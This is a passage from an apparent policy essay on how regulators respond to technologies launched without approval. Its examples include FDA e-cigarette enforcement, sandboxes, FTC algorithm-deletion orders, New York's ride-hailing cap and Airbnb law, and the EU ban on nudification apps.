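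By then the FDA had already relaxed its enforcement. Its *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), issued in May, stated that unauthorized products remained illegal but that the agency lacked the resources to pursue them all. The FDA generally would not prioritize action against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications had passed the first checks and were awaiting a decision. To qualify, flavored e-cigarettes also needed data on their health effects. The agency promised to publish a list of the qualifying products.

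This is close to de facto legitimation, though the guidance does not bind the FDA, which can still act against any product. Senior officials in the agency's tobacco center had not expected the decision, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Pediatricians, parents and health groups sued to overturn the guidance (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). The maker of one flavored brand asked to join the case on the FDA's side because losing the policy could push its products off shelves (Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*).

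In September the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider replacing its approval rules. One reason it gave was "the widespread development of an illicit and unregulated market."

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids blames this failure on weak enforcement. In *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass*, its president, Richardson (2026), called the May policy a gift to the largest tobacco companies. Among the industry's defenders, the Tax Foundation argues that the FDA created the illegal market by refusing almost everything. Each side can be partly right, because the agency approved too few products to satisfy demand and could not stop companies from selling unapproved ones. Both problems would have been much smaller if the FDA had required approval before millions of people used e-cigarettes.

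### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) makes the best-known general argument against requiring permission. Thierer argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits, insurance, competition and changing habits. He has also criticized the American review of AI models.

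His main reason is that delay also has victims, although they are harder to identify. A patient who dies waiting for a drug rarely knows that a faster review would have helped. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened drug approval in 1962. Robotaxis raise the same issue. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that allowing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades than waiting until they are nearly perfect. That benefit depends on the cars improving with use and on regulators being able to tell when they have become safer.

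Thierer also argues that approval protects established companies, which can afford the paperwork and have more to lose from competition. American tobacco law is an example. It exempts cigarettes that were on the market in February 2007 from the review that e-cigarettes need, although cigarettes are far more dangerous. But slow approval also hurts large companies that obey the rules when the rules are not enforced against their competitors. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds, two of the biggest tobacco companies, complained that late reviews held back their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flooded the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

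### The precautionary reply

Supporters of the precautionary principle think that uncertainty is a poor reason to delay protection against possible serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted a version of this principle for the environment at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Supporters reply to Thierer that lawsuits come too late for some injuries, and that a bankrupt company cannot pay its victims. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide around 1960. Few of these children were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

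The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because refusing a new technology also carries risks. A regulator who delays a vaccine to avoid side effects accepts more deaths from the disease. The principle is more useful when only one of the choices is reversible.

A simple comparison shows when a review is worth the wait. It is worthwhile if

c × h × L > D

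Here h is the chance that the product is seriously harmful, L is the loss if it is, c is the chance that the review catches the problem and prevents the loss, and D is the loss from the delay.

Suppose a pre-launch review would delay a product by a year, at a cost of $100 million. The product has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the review would catch half of such problems. If a recall would limit the loss to $1 billion, the review saves 0.5 × 0.02 × $1 billion, or $10 million on average, and regulators should let the product launch without it. If the harm is irreversible and comes to $50 billion, the review saves $500 million on average and is worth the delay. At these odds, the loss has to exceed $10 billion to justify the delay.

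Thierer's case is therefore strongest for products whose harm is modest and easy to stop. A city can collect badly parked scooters in a few days, so a short trial with a cap risks little and a long ban is hard to justify. The case for precaution is stronger for a currency that might have spread to a billion people, or for an AI model with downloadable weights, although the American pre-release review covers only closed models. E-cigarettes are harder to classify because teenagers can stay addicted for years, but each year of delay also leaves some adults smoking cigarettes. A regulator could reasonably treat products aimed at teenagers differently from those aimed at adult smokers.

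The comparison also depends on c. A review that cannot detect the harm does not prevent it but still delays the launch. Small trials can show whether scooters block sidewalks, but they are poor at detecting harms that appear only after millions of people have adopted a product, such as more traffic.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from particular rules. It is a compromise between the two positions. The company can learn from real use, as Thierer wants, but the limit on customers keeps it from growing too big to ban before the regulator decides.

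Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known regulatory sandbox in 2016 for financial companies. It received 146 applications for the first two groups and accepted 50. In a 2017 review, the regulator reported that about 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first group were moving toward a wider launch. The regulator had picked promising companies, so many of them might have launched without the sandbox.

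*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, compares companies already admitted to the British sandbox with similar companies that entered later. This was possible because the sandbox admitted companies in successive groups. Entry was associated with a 15% increase in the capital a company raised over the next two years. This is fairly good evidence that sandboxes help companies find investors, perhaps because a regulator's attention reassures them. It does not show whether customers were safer or whether regulators wrote better rules afterward.

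The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for damage to other people. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance and that some of it is useful. On this view, developers and regulators have to work out together what an abstract requirement means for a particular system, and fixing the answer too soon would stop them from learning. The argument is theoretical, and the AI sandboxes are too new to test it. Their rules are also unsettled, since the 2026 amendment to the Act changed them.

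A sandbox also needs an authority willing to run it. When the Dutch government revised its taxi law in 2015, it proposed "experimental spaces", at first only in rural areas, where the usual rules would not apply. Probably because of Uber's lobbying, a majority in parliament voted to extend them to cities, which could have let UberPop return legally for a time. By February 2019, no Dutch municipality had set one up for UberPop.

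## Remedies that apply after launch

Once a technology is in wide use, an authority that does not want to ban it can still take away what a company gained by launching first, or reduce the use to a less harmful level.

The two affect a company's decision to launch differently. In the earlier comparison, launching was worth $45 million and asking for permission about $29 million. If the company expects the city to limit every operator to half the scale, a legal business is worth $50 million instead of $100 million. Launching is then worth $20 million and asking about $15 million, so launching is still the better choice. The limit reduces the harm but leaves the first company ahead. The city would also have to add about $6 million in expected penalties to make asking the better choice.

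| Tool | Takes away the gain | Cuts back the use |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion order | Yes, if the model is still worth something | Until the company trains a replacement |
| Fine | Yes, if it exceeds the profit | Only indirectly |
| Liability of executives | No | Sometimes, if they fear a trial |
| Cap on numbers | No | Yes |
| Minimum pay | Some of it | A little |
| Checks by platforms | No | Yes |
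| Ban on one function | No | Yes |
| Sunset clause, an expiry date in a law | No | Yes, if lawmakers let the permission lapse |

### Deletion orders

A deletion order requires a company to destroy data it gathered unlawfully and, in some cases, the models it trained on that data. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement during training, argues that a company allowed to keep the model after deleting the data benefits permanently from its violation. If the penalty is also lower than the price of a license, taking the data without one is rational.

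The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). The company, Cambridge Analytica, had already shut down. One FTC commissioner complained that earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep facial recognition technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data, according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*.

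The first working company to receive such an order was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it had switched on face recognition automatically for most users, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The final order of May 2021 set out three steps:

1. Within 30 days, Everalbum had to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
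2. Within 90 days, it had to destroy its "face embeddings", the sets of numbers that describe a face, for every user who had not expressly agreed to them.
3. Within the same 90 days, it had to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed even partly with its users' biometric data.

After each step, the company had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and after a year it had to submit a full compliance report. A privacy group asked the agency to publish that report, and the agency agreed, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

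By then the company had renamed itself Paravision and sold face recognition to businesses and governments. Paravision reported that it had deleted everything on time and that none of the technology it sold had been trained on Ever's photos. It had closed the app in September 2020, before the order. Paravision's *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service* promised customers the same accuracy as before. The order therefore seems to have done the business little harm, although Ever's photos may have helped it get started. The FTC's main evidence that the models were gone was the company's sworn statement.

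The next order, in March 2022, concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The FTC alleged that they had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without parents' permission. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data of any child whose parents had not consented, along with any models built from children's data, and swear that they had done so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that nobody had identified any such model. That part of the order may have destroyed nothing, but it showed other companies that they could be forced to destroy their own models.

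Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more of them in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods, and that employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to identify outside companies that had received them and tell those companies to delete them too, according to HIPAA Journal. Rite Aid also had to delete algorithms developed from the images, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every year.

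Rite Aid's order combined both kinds of remedy. It banned the company from using facial recognition and required it to delete the images and what it had built from them. But the deletion requirement didn't cover faulty software trained on other pictures, so a vendor could keep selling such software to other stores.

The FTC used the remedy several more times, including in 2024 against the location-data company X-Mode and the antivirus maker Avast. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored people's likelihood of running out of money. Alipay had built it with data on about 40 million users of another payment service, who had not properly consented.

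The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. In March 2026 Mark Meador, one of its commissioners, said that people saw deletions as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). That day the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no payment and no deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data had not required deletion either.

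Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with any models trained on them, and certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the data. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the company did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Facial recognition changes a great deal in twelve years, so the models were probably worth little by then, whatever they had earned before.

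### Why no frontier model has been deleted

By early December 2026, no regulator or court had publicly ordered a developer to delete a frontier model. Nearly all the FTC's deletion orders came from settlements. Cambridge Analytica did not agree to its order, but it did not contest it either. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would fight a deletion order, and the FTC has never had to defend the remedy against such an opponent.

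Deletion would also be a crude penalty. The central objection in *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) is that it can be grossly disproportionate, because an order can cover a model no matter how little the unlawful data contributed to it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model on ten trillion words, of which it took one million unlawfully. Deleting the model would cost the developer $100 million over 0.00001% of the data. Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider how culpable the company was, how much each side would suffer, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

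Private plaintiffs have sought court orders against AI companies whose products were already in use. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it asked for the "destruction" of ChatGPT's models and training data. About 100 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, as The Conversation's *Could a court really order the destruction of ChatGPT?* explained. That case is undecided. In March 2025 a federal judge refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic over the training of Claude. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* concluded that such orders were still a long way off, though not because they were technically impossible.

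The FTC's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle end in a deletion order. International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agency's subpoenas ask for marketing materials as well as internal documents. This suggests that the agency is looking for broken promises, as it did in the Everalbum case. But it has been moving toward lighter enforcement on AI. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the FTC reopened and set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a small AI writing company, partly because the order burdened innovation.

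Delay is another obstacle, because an order that arrived three years late would destroy a model hardly anyone still used. A court would need to order a payment to take away the money the model had brought in.

### New York limits ride-hailing after all

New York City's cap on ride-hailing let the companies keep their gains but stopped them from growing. In August 2018, three years after Mayor de Blasio dropped the idea, the City Council stopped issuing new licenses for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. The number of for-hire vehicles had risen from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000. Cars already licensed could stay on the road, so nobody lost a service or a job on the day the law passed. That made the cap much easier to pass than a ban.

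The city extended the cap in 2019, and a state judge dismissed Uber's lawsuit against it that year. Five years after the vote, the total was still around 100,000. The cap was clearly holding numbers down, although the pandemic had also driven many people out of the business. When the city reopened licensing for electric cars in October 2023, thousands of people applied before a court halted the applications the next month.

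The cap made existing vehicle licenses valuable because nobody could get a new one, which New York should have expected from its experience with taxi medallions. Drivers without a vehicle license had to rent a licensed car, often for several hundred dollars a week, so part of what they earned went to whoever had been licensed in time. The cap also didn't control where the cars went. The city tried to cut the share of time they spent cruising without a passenger in the busiest part of Manhattan from 41% to 31%, but a judge struck down that rule as arbitrary in December 2019.

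The council's other measure was a pay floor, which took effect in February 2019. It was meant to give drivers at least $17.22 an hour after expenses, roughly what it cost to employ someone at the city's $15 minimum wage. James Parrott and Michael Reich, the economists the city had commissioned to design the floor, estimated that 85% of drivers had been earning less.

The rule sets a minimum for each trip. At first it was 63.1 cents a mile plus 28.7 cents a minute, divided by the share of working time that drivers spent with a passenger, then 58%. For a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles, this gives

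(0.631 × 7.5 + 0.287 × 30) / 0.58 = $23.00

If drivers had passengers only half the time, the minimum pay for the same trip would be about $26.70. Because the formula divides by the share of time drivers have passengers, the companies have a reason not to put more cars on the road than they need. Before the rule, an idle driver cost Uber nothing and shortened its customers' wait.

In 2020, Parrott and Reich studied the results with another economist, Dmitri Koustas, and found that drivers' pay per trip had risen by about 9% and that passengers did not wait longer. Two of the three had designed the policy, so they were not neutral. A new state surcharge of $2.75 on rides in much of Manhattan also began the same month as the pay rule, which makes it hard to say how much of any change in fares or ridership came from the rule. Higher pay per trip did not always mean higher weekly pay. Lyft and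 then Uber began locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low, which kept the share of time drivers spent with passengers high but left some drivers unable to work the hours they wanted.

### Making rental platforms check

New York had tried to limit Airbnb for more than a decade by pursuing its hosts. A 2010 state law prohibited renting out most apartments for less than 30 days unless the host stayed there too. But to prove a violation, an inspector generally had to enter the apartment while a paying guest was there. In 2016 the state also banned advertising such rentals. Airbnb sued, then dropped its case against the city after the city agreed to fine only hosts.

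New York City began enforcing Local Law 18 on September 5, 2023. Hosts must register with the city, live in the home, be present during the stay and take no more than two guests. Platforms must check a host's registration before processing a booking, and can be fined up to $1,500 for each booking they process for an unregistered host. Airbnb called the law a de facto ban and sued, but a judge dismissed the case in August 2023.

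The number of short-term Airbnb listings in New York City fell from about 22,000 in August to roughly 3,000 in October. The city no longer had to catch tens of thousands of hosts one at a time, because a handful of companies could block unregistered bookings with software they already had. The companies also had much more to lose than individual hosts. Airbnb had reported net revenue of $85 million from short-term rentals in the city in 2022, and penalties of $1,500 each on a few tens of thousands of illegal bookings would have equaled that amount.

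Part of the fall happened because the city was slow to process applications. When enforcement began, it had received about 3,800 and approved fewer than 300. Many hosts changed their minimum stay to 30 nights, a length the law does not cover, and others moved to sites that were harder to monitor.

The effect on rents is disputed. A year later, Airbnb argued that the law had failed because rents were still rising and hotels had become more expensive. Supporters replied that rents might have risen faster without it. The size of the market explains some of the disagreement. If 10,000 homes had returned to ordinary tenants, they would have been only 0.3% of the city's 3.7 million homes, far too few to noticeably affect average rents. But a 2023 city survey found only about 33,000 apartments vacant and available to rent, so the same 10,000 would have given apartment hunters almost a third more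 to choose from. Nobody knows how many returned, since a home with a 30-night minimum may still be rented to visitors.

### The European ban on nudification apps

A nudification app uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic naked picture. In September 2023, more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had made and shared such pictures of them. Similar cases followed in other countries, but the AI Act of 2024 did not ban the apps. It only required people who publish deepfakes to label them, which is little help to a girl whose classmates already know the picture is fake.

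Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought the practice to a large social platform. From late December 2025, users of X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and it often posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, and that around 23,000 of them appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature in January, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and several regulators opened inquiries.

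The European Commission proposed its amendment to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify rules. Legislators added a ban on nudification apps after the Grok scandal, and it began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban became enforceable about eleven months after the scandal, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The ban moved fast because a bill was already in progress and few companies wanted to defend nudification in public.

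The ban prohibits selling or using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such images. A company can keep its image generator if it blocks this use, so the ban took nothing away from most users. Regulators must decide what counts as reasonable when people keep finding ways around the blocks.

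### Fines, executives and expiry dates

A fine takes away the gain from breaking a rule only if its size depends on that gain. Spain's consumer ministry fined Airbnb about €64 million in December 2025 over more than 65,000 advertisements that broke local rules, many for homes without a proper license. The ministry set the fine at six times the profit Airbnb made from the advertisements after being warned about them. With a fine that size, breaking the rule is unprofitable if the chance of being fined exceeds one in six. Airbnb said it would challenge the decision. The judgments against Meta in New Mexico were far larger, but they were based on the number of violations, so the totals had no fixed relation to what the company had earned.

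Holding executives personally liable works because they cannot treat a penalty as a business expense. French police detained two Uber executives, Thibaud Simphal and Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, on June 29, 2015, over UberPop. Uber suspended the service in France four days later, after months of paying its drivers' fines. The arrests were probably not the only reason, because taxi drivers had rioted the week before and Uber cited its drivers' safety. In 2016 a Paris court fined the company €800,000 and the two men €20,000 and €30,000, suspending half of each sum. Gore-Coty's conviction did not end his career, since he later ran Uber's delivery business worldwide, and the prospect of a trial seems to have put more pressure on the executives and the company than the sentence did.

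American authorities have begun to name AI executives too. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI and Sam Altman from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An order naming Altman would make him personally answerable for disobeying it.

A law with a sunset clause expires if legislators do nothing. The US National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk in 2001 without a court's approval. In 2006 a secret court accepted Section 215 of the Patriot Act as the legal basis. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, exposed the program in 2013, and an appeals court held in May 2015 that the statute had never authorized it. Section 215 was due to expire on June 1. Supporters could not save the program by blocking a reform bill, because they would then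 lose the whole section. Congress let the section lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended bulk collection. What remained of the power expired in 2020.

Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, when the public and many legislators did not know how the agency was using it. An expiry date makes legislators vote again, but they can only correct a practice they know about. Temporary limits can also become permanent, as New York's one-year pause on licenses did.

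### Late evidence, distant companies and surviving copies

All of these remedies need evidence, which tends to arrive years after the company has benefited. Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020, but the FTC did not bring its case until December 2023, when the company was already in bankruptcy. The OkCupid case began with a newspaper article in 2019, five years after OkCupid shared the photos, and took almost seven more years to settle. The resulting order bars OkCupid for 20 years from misrepresenting its data practices but imposes no compliance program, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes.

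When an authority cannot enforce an order against a company, as has happened with Clearview in Europe, it can turn to the businesses that the company depends on. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, because the company had left the country and kept selling a product it had copied from a rival, Equustek. But an American court soon blocked enforcement of that order in the United States. European regulators could take the same approach to foreign nudification apps through app stores and payment companies, at least for apps that charge money.

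A company that a court can reach may still follow the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. In 2021, an American court ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment methods outside its App Store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through them. In 2025, the court held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on those purchases. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how courts and agencies can halt AI systems, reports that an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy.

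Compliance is easy to check when anyone can see a price or count licensed cars, but it is much harder to check that a company has deleted a model. *The Law of Stop* explains that a company can copy a model's weights quickly, and that further training can make a copy difficult to recognize. An agency that supervises a company for years may learn enough to check, but a court that issues a single order usually lacks the access and the expertise.

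Nobody can recall open weights, so even an honest developer can't comply fully. The EU can punish someone who uses a downloaded image model to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, and it can fine a company that offers such a model without safeguards, but it can't remove the pictures from the phones of everyone who received them.
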